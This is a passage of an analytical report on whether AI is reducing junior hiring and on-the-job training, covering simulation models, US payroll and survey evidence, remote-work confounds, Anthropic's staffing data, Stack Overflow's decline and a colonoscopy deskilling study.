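Anthropic's falling share of junior hires suggests a future with few beginners, but Catrinescu predicts something different in a single-author working paper revised in October 2026. She programmed the paper's simulation with Anthropic's Claude. She extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with juniors and seniors. Juniors do codified tasks, which are written down well enough for a language model to learn, and seniors do tacit ones.

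At first, AI raises juniors' productivity on their tasks by 49% and seniors' productivity on theirs by only 19%, so the firm needs fewer juniors. In the model's baseline, junior headcount reaches its lowest point in the second quarter of 2027, 19% below its 2022 level. After that, AI suppliers keep turning tacit tasks into codified ones by learning from many firms at once. Work moves from seniors to cheaper juniors who use AI, and the junior share of headcount rises from 58% in 2022 to 66% in 2035.

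The date deserves little weight because, as Catrinescu says, it depends on the speed of AI adoption that she imposes on the model. The junior share rises because seniors leave. A team with 10 seniors and 13.6 juniors in 2022 has 6.8 seniors and 13.1 juniors in 2035, and junior headcount does not return to its 2022 level by 2052.

This is also consistent with the models of broken training. By 2035 the juniors' average skill in the modelled firm has fallen from 0.73 to 0.39, and the firm produces new seniors at 36% of the old rate. From 2032 it has fewer seniors than it needs. The lost output is only 1.5% of the firm's work in 2035 but reaches 9% in 2050, too late to worry a manager who expects to stay three years. The number of junior jobs could therefore look healthy while training was failing.

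The firm can avoid most of this by giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI cannot yet do and letting them do it unaided. The number of seniors then stays within 2% of what the firm needs until 2050. However, the firm immediately starts losing about 4% of its output each year because some work is done badly.

The model implies that firms needed 17% to 31% fewer seniors by mid-2026, but payroll data show senior employment flat or rising in the same occupations. Catrinescu attributes the gap to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they do not strictly need. She may be right, but her model leaves out growing demand, which could also delay or shrink the later fall in seniors.

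### Five lean years in an invented pipeline

A simple example shows why the damage appears so late. A hypothetical firm promotes 5 people a year to senior posts after five years of training, and hires no seniors from outside. Seniors work for 20 years, so the firm has 100 of them. For five years it takes on only 3 trainees a year, and then it returns to 5.

| Years | Promoted each year | Retiring each year | Seniors at the end |
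|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 5–10 | 3 | 5 | 90 |
| 10–25 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 25–30 | 5 | 3 | 100 |

Nothing seems wrong until year 5, when the cut is already over. The number of seniors doesn't return to 100 until year 30, when the last of the small cohorts has retired. The firm loses 200 years of senior work because it failed to train 10 people who would each have worked for 20 years.

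This shortage of seniors lasts a long time but is not yet self-reinforcing, because nothing here makes the firm delegate more and normal intake eventually ends the shortage. It would become much worse if trainees needed seniors to teach them. Suppose the firm can take on only one trainee a year for every 20 seniors. The shortage then reduces the next intake, and the number of seniors falls to about 83 in year 25 before settling permanently near 87. Caosun and Aral mention the danger of having too few experienced people left to teach, but they do not model it.

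The example assumes that the firm always needs 100 seniors. If AI made each senior 19% more productive, as in Catrinescu's calibration, 84 would be enough and the cut would never leave the firm short. If its workload grew by 2% a year without such gains, it would need 122 seniors by year 10. It would then be 22 short without the cut and 32 short with it.

It also assumes that the firm cannot make up the loss. If the firm took on 7 trainees a year from year 5 to year 10, it would have 100 seniors again by year 15, although 90 seniors would have to teach 35 trainees, where 100 used to teach 25. If seniors retired two years later, there would be no shortage. The firm could also hire experienced people from a competitor, but only if the competitor had kept training. And juniors may find other ways to learn. Catrinescu leaves open whether people can become experts by working through AI and answering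 for its mistakes. She also suggests that programmers could study published accounts of past failures, though nobody publishes accounts of a single firm's clients and old systems.

The last assumption is that AI does not replace seniors too. If it could do all of their work, the firm would depend on it completely, but the missing 10 would not harm the firm until the AI failed. If AI can do only some of their work, the firm can still run short of seniors. In Catrinescu's baseline, the firm needs 28% fewer seniors in 2035 than in 2022 but has 32% fewer, because training has shrunk faster than the need for them.

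### What nobody has measured

Several of these results depend on numbers the modellers chose. Catrinescu knows of no measurement of how fast AI suppliers turn tacit work into codified work, how much a firm's own systems learn from its seniors' corrections, or what share of a firm's tacit work is specific to that firm. If suppliers codify tacit work at a rate close to zero, the later rise in the junior share does not occur in her model. Instead, firms keep their seniors and permanently employ fewer juniors. She says this outcome would also fit the 2026 data.

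Nobody has measured κ, the speed at which employees lose and regain skill, for a workforce either. Caosun and Aral use 0.3 in most examples and 0.1 where expertise takes about a decade to build. The lower value lengthens the half-life of recovery from 2.3 years to nearly seven. Park and colleagues fit their forgetting rate to a single comparison in each of four fields, including colonoscopy. They acknowledge that this leaves "zero degrees of freedom", so almost any model with an adjustable rate would have matched.

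Park and colleagues' model differs most from Caosun and Aral's on relearning. In Caosun and Aral's model, people regain skill as fast as they lost it, while in Park and colleagues', relearning gets harder the more people have forgotten. A researcher could compare the two by testing people before, during and for several years after their use of AI. A single test on the day they stop would do less to distinguish the models, because it would measure only the size of the loss, which is mostly similar in both.

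## Employment and hiring statistics for young workers

A shortage of senior staff may take a decade to appear, but any drop in the hiring of beginners should show up in payroll records within months. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a drop in records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They first published their results in August 2025 and revised them a year later.

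Their sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. Software development is among the most exposed occupations and construction work is among the least.

By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in the other three groups. The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

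The 19% figure is the gap between young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. If each group had employed 100 young people in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the exposed occupations would have employed 89 by June 2026 and the others 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so a building boom could widen it without any firm replacing a junior with AI. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, and employment at all ages rose by about 6%.

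The 19% is also a raw figure. The 13% and 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 came from regressions with firm controls, which compare more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm. If a struggling software company freezes all recruitment, the raw gap grows, but the comparison within the company does not change. With firm controls and few sample restrictions, the new data show a fall of about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the next. Under the stricter sample rules of the first version, the firm-controlled estimate for the most exposed group has roughly halved and is no longer statistically significant, even though the raw gap has grown.

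The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures every month, and its release of October 21, 2026 still shows the decline deepening. But its breakdown by sex suggests that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations may be growing more slowly. Since November 2022, employment of young women has fallen by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed fifth, a difference of 5.8 points. Over the past year it fell in both, by 5.4% and 3.6%, a difference of 1.8 points. For young men, the difference narrowed from 5.2 points to 4.2. The slowdown may be noise, since the least exposed fifth employs only 6.4% of the people in the sample.

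### Fewer hires

Suppose an office has 100 young employees and 30 of them leave each year. If it hires only 26 replacements, it will have 96 a year later without laying anyone off.

The payroll data fit this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears on a firm's payroll and a separation when a worker disappears from it. Both have become rarer since 2022. Among young people, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. But hiring rates in the two groups of jobs diverged after 2022.

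A national survey gives weaker support. *Labor market impacts of AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks for which people already use Claude at work, with extra weight for automated use. It then used the government's Current Population Survey to see how often 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. About 2% a month started one in less exposed occupations, and this rate held steady. The monthly rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% below the 2022 level, a drop that Anthropic calls "just barely" statistically significant. The study found no such drop among people over 25.

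Anthropic also points out that the young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to college. People also misreport job changes in surveys.

Neither study observes which employers use AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger came closer to doing so by searching US job advertisements for firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at those firms fell because hiring slowed rather than because more junior workers left or were promoted. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

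Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't can mislead, because firms choose when to adopt. A firm that is already cutting costs may both recruit an AI specialist and hire fewer beginners, which would make the effect of AI look larger than it is. But a firm that stops hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work next year still counts as a non-adopter. Comparing it with adopters would understate the effect of AI and miss anticipatory disinvestment entirely.

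The best evidence that AI is part of the cause comes from differences in how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude (automated use) from those in which they mostly work with it (collaborative use). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automated use, but it has no clear link to collaborative use. The association with automated use is weaker among older workers. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

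Pay has barely changed, and in the payroll data, starting pay for young people shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. In the law-firm example, an apprenticeship that had become unprofitable could survive if the trainee accepted a lower wage. Employers instead seem to be hiring fewer juniors at the usual rates, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

### Over-hiring, interest rates and education

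Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, often held by graduates, and many people can do them from home. The table shows how the estimate changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for these features. The estimate compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms in the sample since 2018.

| Control | Difference in growth |
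|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points, significant only at the 10% level |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were over by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and over-hiring cannot account for them unless employers overcorrected for more than three years.

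Interest rates are an obvious possible cause of the gap, because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and controlling for interest rates leaves the estimate unchanged. That control is a weak test, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and those responses mainly reflect goods-producing industries. It could miss the effect of expensive credit on software firms and consultancies. However, leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result, so interest rates would have to explain the gap in other kinds of office work too.

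Differences in education weaken the AI explanation most. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduates' jobs with other people's. If the market for young graduates has weakened for a separate reason, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, perhaps half of the 18 points is unrelated to AI. But AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this control as a range. Poorer schooling among graduates can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears in occupations that employ few graduates.

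It is also unclear how far the payroll result applies to the country as a whole, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

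The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the exposed jobs, although some of this comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its responses. The evidence that employers are taking on fewer young workers is therefore much stronger for white-collar services than for the whole economy.

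### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler think researchers have blamed AI too quickly. Jobs that are more exposed to AI also tend to be better suited to working from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Software developers and management consultants, for example, rank near the top on both measures. A study that includes only AI exposure will therefore also pick up much of the effect of remote work.

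Remote work probably harms beginners. A manager who sits beside a trainee notices when she is stuck, but a trainee whose manager is at home has to ask for help. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that sitting near co-workers increased the feedback software engineers received by 18%. Because remote beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, firms have less reason to hire them.

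To separate the effects of remote work and AI, Lambert and Schindler use 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they consider each separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either one predicts that juniors' share of new hires will be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they include both in the same equation, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later shifted their hiring towards experienced people.

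The Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that juniors' share of hiring started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. This timing supports remote work as an explanation for the decline. But Deming also argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which made them easier for machines to take over. If so, part of what looks like an effect of remote work may be the first stage of delegation to AI.

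Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's equation to the ADP records and got the opposite result. With AI exposure and remote work both included, one standard deviation more AI exposure lowered juniors' share of hires by 1.5 percentage points by 2025, while remote work had a slightly positive effect. They attribute the difference to the data. ADP's records come from payrolls, mostly at larger US firms, and identify juniors by age. Lambert and Schindler's data come from online CVs in four countries and identify juniors by role and work history. Neither approach is clearly better, but a 40-year-old career changer would count as a junior in the CV data and not in ADP's.

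Remote work doesn't easily explain why, in the payroll data, AI-exposed occupations lag even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. It is also hard to attribute the fall in early 2022 to AI. Both causes probably contribute, but their shares remain unknown.

This dispute matters because harder re-entry counts toward the ratchet only if delegation caused it. If firms avoid beginners mainly because of remote work, they could start hiring them again by supervising them better, without using less AI. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic about this. But if firms don't resume hiring beginners, they will run short of experienced people whatever the original cause, and may then turn to AI for lack of staff.

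### Why unemployment has not soared

Unemployment among recent US graduates was about 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures collected by Catrinescu. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) argues that a rate of little more than 5% is not a "job apocalypse", although the gap between young graduates and graduates of all ages seems to be widening. Anthropic's study found no increase in unemployment among young people in exposed occupations. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026), the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, repeated the analysis in July 2026 with newer data on exposed workers in general. He again found no relative increase in unemployment, but acknowledged that hiring of young people had softened.

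These figures rule out mass displacement but are compatible with employers hiring fewer graduates. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so graduates who have never worked aren't assigned to one. Graduates who take other jobs, or stay at university instead of looking for work, aren't counted as unemployed. Suppose exposed employers hire 11 fewer of every 100 graduates looking for work. If six of those 11 take other jobs, three stay at university and two keep looking, the unemployment rate rises by only about two percentage points. The New York Fed also counts 42% of recent graduates as underemployed, which broadly means they are in jobs that don't require a degree.

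*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that AI is probably not to blame because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to it. A general slowdown would explain the rise in both groups more simply. But graduates who miss out on office jobs may take work that non-graduates would otherwise have had, in which case AI would also raise unemployment among people whose jobs it cannot do.

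Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other workers before the pandemic, and that the difference has been widening since early 2021, when hardly any firm used generative AI. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into roles people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in their unemployment. Anyone who uses graduate unemployment as evidence of an AI effect has to explain why the difference began widening before generative AI was widely used. These findings don't settle the cause of the payroll gap, which continued to grow through 2026.

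Job advertisements are consistent with a shift towards hiring experienced workers. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. Applicants with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, so beginners were competing with experienced workers for fewer openings. The reason for the shift cannot be determined from the advertisements.

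The most direct evidence against a large effect of AI comes from Denmark. According to Lambert and Schindler, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of who uses AI to official records of pay and working hours, and found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The surveys avoid the need to guess at AI use from job titles. However, the study covers an early period. The Stanford lab says that with the fullest controls, the declines in the US payroll data become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier declines. Pay and hours also describe only people who have jobs, so they are a poor guide to what happened to beginners who were not hired.

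Catrinescu reports that official bodies are also cautious about blaming AI. The European Central Bank attributes the weak job market for young people mainly to a cyclical slowdown, even though their employment in information and communication fell by 18.6% in the euro area in three years. It says existing evidence isn't yet enough to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, judges that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

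Both judgements concern young people in general, and even a large effect on a few occupations would barely change national totals. The International Labour Organization estimates that 6.1% of the world's young workers are in occupations highly susceptible to disruption by AI. If employment in those occupations fell by 19%, total youth employment would fall by about 1.2%, which an ordinary slowdown could easily hide.

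### Could the intake recover?

Firms can change their hiring quickly in either direction. Employers surveyed in autumn 2025 planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by the spring they planned to hire 5.6% more, according to figures from the National Association of Colleges and Employers that Catrinescu cites. These figures describe planned hiring for all kinds of jobs, including many that AI barely affects. But nothing in the payroll data suggests that a firm that hired few juniors in 2025 could not hire more in 2027. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in their summary of the August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they do not know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

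Headcounts also don't measure training, which can fail even when junior jobs are plentiful, as in Catrinescu's forecast. Researchers could get a rough idea of whether expertise is being lost by following the same people as they age. Those aged 26 to 30 in June 2026 were roughly 22 to 26 when ChatGPT came out. If employers only delayed hiring them, their employment gap should close as they get older, but if they missed their chance to enter the occupation, it should persist into older age groups.

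So far the results are ambiguous. Among 26- to 30-year-olds at firms in the sample since 2018, employment growth was 5 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that is not statistically significant. At firms in the sample since 2021, the gap was 7 points and statistically significant. The gap for 22- to 25-year-olds is 18 or 19 points. Many of the older group found their first job before ChatGPT existed, so their smaller gap does not show that people catch up as they get older. A better test will be possible after 2028, when people who were 22 in 2024 start to turn 26.

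With occupation data, researchers would still lose track of anyone who ended up in a different line of work. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this problem by measuring exposure through a graduate's college subject, which stays the same whatever job the person takes, so a computer science graduate who sells insurance remains in the comparison.

Even a lasting gap would establish only one of the two steps in self-reinforcing dependence. The other step is that firms that hired fewer juniors go on to delegate more because they are short of people. The payroll records cannot show this because they do not measure how much work each firm delegates. The gap could also keep widening because the tools keep improving. Distinguishing between these explanations would require linking each firm's hiring to its later use of AI, which ADP's records do not yet allow because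 the firms are anonymous.

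## What employers, universities and online forums show about training

Researchers cannot ask the firms in ADP's payroll records why they hired fewer beginners or how they train the ones they have, because the firms are anonymous. Anthropic has published its staffing figures and its managers' reasons. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) presents the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic. The others work at MIT and the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV.

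### More juniors, but fewer per senior

Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, but the company was growing so fast that the number of juniors on its staff probably rose. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures that allow a rough estimate. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical departments' share of its workforce fell from 61% to 56%. Within those departments, the junior share has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025. For every 1,000 employees a year ago, that implies about 128 junior technical staff then and 235 now. If the junior share was already below 21% a year ago, the increase was larger.

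Places for beginners have therefore become scarcer only relative to the number of experienced staff whom those beginners might one day replace. In the same calculation, juniors increase from 128 to 235, while experienced technical staff increase from 482 to 1,445. If training takes five years and a senior career lasts 20, as in the invented pipeline, the 128 juniors would produce about 26 seniors a year, slightly more than the 24 who would retire. The 235 juniors would produce 47 a year, while 72 seniors would retire.

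Anthropic is too young a company to have many employees retiring, and it can rely on hiring people other companies have trained, as long as those companies keep training them.

AI probably explains part of the change. The number of juniors grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. Performance engineers, who make software run faster, were among the most affected, and one interviewee said the team's hiring needs had changed almost overnight. In an April 2026 survey, a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

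People outside technical teams are also doing some work that might once have trained a junior programmer. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in the Financial Express, describes a sales representative who used AI to build a dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Small internal tools such as these make good first projects for a programmer because mistakes in them rarely reach a customer.

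Growth is another possible explanation, because a company that triples in a year may want experienced people to lead its new teams, with or without AI. Anthropic also sells the technology whose effects it is describing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing. The Guardian noted that Anthropic could go public as soon as November, and investors may like to hear that its agents replace paid staff.

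The company moves existing employees into new roles and is developing a system to identify jobs at risk, but it is not restoring junior hiring. The report, as quoted by Token Runner, concedes that none of these measures "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

### Who answers a beginner's questions

Juniors who have jobs can still miss out on training if their colleagues don't teach them. In its August 2025 staff study, Anthropic (2025) found that employees were asking Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that they now took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to him less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

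About half of the 53 staff interviewed said they worked with their colleagues as much as before, so the evidence for lost mentoring comes from only some of them. The interviewees volunteered and were not anonymous. Nobody measured what the juniors had learned. Counting the questions they asked colleagues would not show this either, because a junior who asks a model how to rename a file has lost nothing by not asking a colleague.

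Some staff said they learn less about a system when Claude does the debugging, which is a less visible loss. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the problem. The engineer gets the right answer either way, but one who relied on Claude may be slower to find the next fault if it is unavailable.

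A later estimate suggests that senior staff have less attention to spare for teaching. Financial Express reports that engineering and research employees would need an estimated 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive Claude sessions produce. Reading a tenth of it would take about 42 hours, a full working week.

This could make an apprenticeship unprofitable even if the trainee's work keeps its value. In the earlier law-firm example, a partner gained $5,000 a year from a trainee after subtracting $15,000 for the time spent teaching. If AI doubles the value of the partner's time, the same teaching costs $30,000 and the partner loses $10,000. If the model can do half of the teaching, the cost returns to $15,000 and the apprenticeship is profitable again. Whether firms keep mentoring may therefore depend both on how much junior work models can do and on how well they teach.

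According to Anthropic's calendar data, the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and the increase was 16% for technical staff who do not manage anyone. These figures give no sign that people have stopped talking to each other. But the calendars do not record whether anyone was teaching in those meetings, and some of the extra time may have gone to coordinating a much larger company.

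### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Programmers used to do some of this teaching in public. Anyone can ask a programming question on Stack Overflow, a website launched in 2008, and other users answer it and vote on the answers. Beginners could learn by reading other people's exchanges, and people who answered had to explain what they knew.

The site was in decline long before language models were good enough to replace it. Users asked over 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and roughly 100,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. By December 2025 the monthly figure was below 4,000. About half of the absolute fall came before ChatGPT, but it took more than eight years, while the rest took three.

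The earlier decline may have happened because users had already answered many common questions, moderators closed duplicates, and newcomers often complained of a hostile reception. If that trend had continued, the number of questions posted to the site each month would have fallen by about 12,000 a year and would still have been over 60,000 at the end of 2025.

The best evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the later fall comes from a comparison with other forums. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the model was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these forums. Experienced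 users also posted less, so the fall was not limited to beginners' questions.

Programmers are posting fewer new answers in public, where other people could read and correct them. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse describes this kind of loss. The loss does not mean that programmers are learning less, since many of them get answers from a model in seconds and the old public answers are still online.

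The decline in new posts on Stack Overflow may also make it harder for firms to go back to programming without AI. If a firm gave up its AI coding tools in 2030, its programmers could still use Stack Overflow, but they would find little about software released after 2023.

### Cuts made on a forecast

Anthropic is not a clear case of anticipatory disinvestment, because it cut junior hiring at about the same time as junior work was being automated. In August 2025, more than half of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Job postings for juniors fell particularly sharply from December. Between then and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold, though more code is not necessarily better code. The managers who cut junior posts that winter could see the increase in their own teams.

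Other technology companies had already hired significantly fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023, according to the investment firm SignalFire, which blamed tighter budgets and growing AI capabilities. ITPro's *‘I don’t think this is on people’s radar’* summarises SignalFire's report.

Even at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, AI had not taken over most junior programming by August 2024. Staff later recalled using Claude in 28% of their work at that time and being 20% more productive as a result. At that rate, about 83 people could do the work of 100, so a firm with a fixed workload had a reason to hire somewhat fewer people. A firm that cut hiring by more was either short of money or counting on better models.

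In August 2025, Business Insider reported on an internal presentation in which the accounting firm PwC planned to cut its US graduate intake by about a third over three years, partly because of AI. Because the plan extended to 2028, it relied at least partly on a forecast of what models would be able to do.

IBM is an earlier example. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office roles. He expected AI to replace about 7,800 of them within five years. Many of these were not training posts, but IBM's reasoning was the same.

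These cases show that some employers cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, but not how common this is. Firms short of money may also prefer to attribute their cuts to AI, since investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales.

Students may be making similar forecasts. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, a North American body, 62% of the university computing departments that responded said undergraduate enrolment had fallen. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2025 has to guess what the job market will be like in 2029. Some may expect AI to write the software by then, while others may have noticed that recent graduates were struggling to find jobs.

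Enrolment can recover, as it did after the dot-com crash of 2000, when it fell for several years and later reached new highs. But anyone who chose a different subject in 2025 would have to go back to study, and employers who changed their minds in 2027 would wait until about 2031 for the students they attracted to graduate. This delay is part of the re-entry cost even for firms that never cut their own training.

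### Plans to hire more beginners

IBM has since changed direction. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that AI was supposed to be able to do. She argued that a company that stops hiring beginners will later run short of mid-level managers and have to poach them from competitors. Outside hires, she said, cost more and take longer to settle in.

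In terms of the re-entry test, IBM is paying now to stop C(t) from rising. Its reversal also suggests that a large, wealthy company can undo an early decision to hire fewer people. But IBM did not say how many beginners it had been hiring, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase is. A firm that cut its intake from 900 to 200 and then tripled it would hire 600, still fewer than before the cut.

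Many other employers say they will hire more beginners. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) covers a report by AMS, a recruitment company owned by Korn Ferry. The report found that 81% of firms plan to increase early-career hiring over the next two years, and 76% of the heads of recruitment who responded said entry-level jobs were not disappearing from their organisations.

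These answers are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in training, but they are weak evidence of a recovery. AMS earns money when companies recruit, and people who run recruitment departments have reasons to expect more recruitment. A firm that goes from five trainees to six also counts the same as one that triples its intake. Plans can change quickly, as US employers' plans for the class of 2026 did. The two years end in 2028, and until then only payroll records can show whether firms are keeping to their plans.

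### What the new junior jobs teach

Even if these firms hire the beginners they promise to, the new jobs may not produce the same kind of experts as the old ones. About half of AMS's respondents said they did not know how their entry-level roles would change. Where firms have already redesigned these roles, juniors use AI to research and summarise material, then review and interpret the output. IBM's junior programmers are to spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

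Reviewing an AI's work is difficult for someone who has never done that work. A security engineer at Anthropic needed experience to spot the danger in a proposal from Claude, which the engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a very talented junior. Another senior engineer said he could judge Claude's answers because he had learned to program the hard way, and that he would worry more about his skills if he were starting out now. A firm that gives this checking to a 22-year-old is asking her to use judgement that her predecessors gained by doing the tasks the model now does.

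AMS's example raises the same problem. AI can already schedule interviews and do the first screening of applicants for junior recruiters, so AMS recommends training juniors earlier to assess candidates and advise hiring managers. Scheduling interviews teaches a recruiter little, but reading 500 weak applications may teach them to recognise a strong one, and a course may not replace that experience.

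The new jobs may still be better training. Juniors who deal with customers in their first year will learn things that earlier juniors learned much later, if at all. At Anthropic, engineers now take on work outside their specialism, and a senior engineer said the tools had made juniors bolder about the projects they attempt. If nobody will need the skills that juniors no longer practise, losing them does no harm, although it would make a return to human work more expensive.

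AMS advises employers to review each junior role task by task and decide which tasks to automate, which to do with AI's help, and which to protect because people learn from them. This resembles the remedy in Catrinescu's model, where juniors do some of the harder work unaided. Some of Anthropic's engineers do something similar on their own initiative, occasionally solving a problem themselves when they know Claude could do it. A junior with a deadline may find that harder to justify unless her manager has set the time aside.

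## Experiments on skill loss and on losing access to AI

Experiments can test whether Anthropic's engineers are right to keep practising without Claude. Researchers give AI to some people and not to others, then take it away from those who had it.

A programmer who does badly on the day she loses her AI tools may have lost a skill she once had, or may never have learned it. She may be able to do the work but refuse to because it is slow and dull. Or she may be out of practice and need a few days to recover. A test on that day cannot distinguish between these explanations, and how hard it would be for her to go back to working without AI depends heavily on which one is true.

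Suppose a firm pays ten programmers $10,000 a month each, and they work at half speed while they practise. If they need a month, going back to working by hand costs $50,000. If they never had the skill and need a year, it costs $600,000. If they have the skill but will only work by hand for 10% more pay, the firm pays an extra $120,000 every year. This yearly expense reduces the yearly gain from going back, G, instead of raising the one-off cost, C(t).

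### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI was not a language model but an image-recognition system that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

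After the tool was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was switched on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, did both sets. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

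The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the fall. The mix of patients did change, because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but people from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas for other reasons. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their earlier figures were partly luck.

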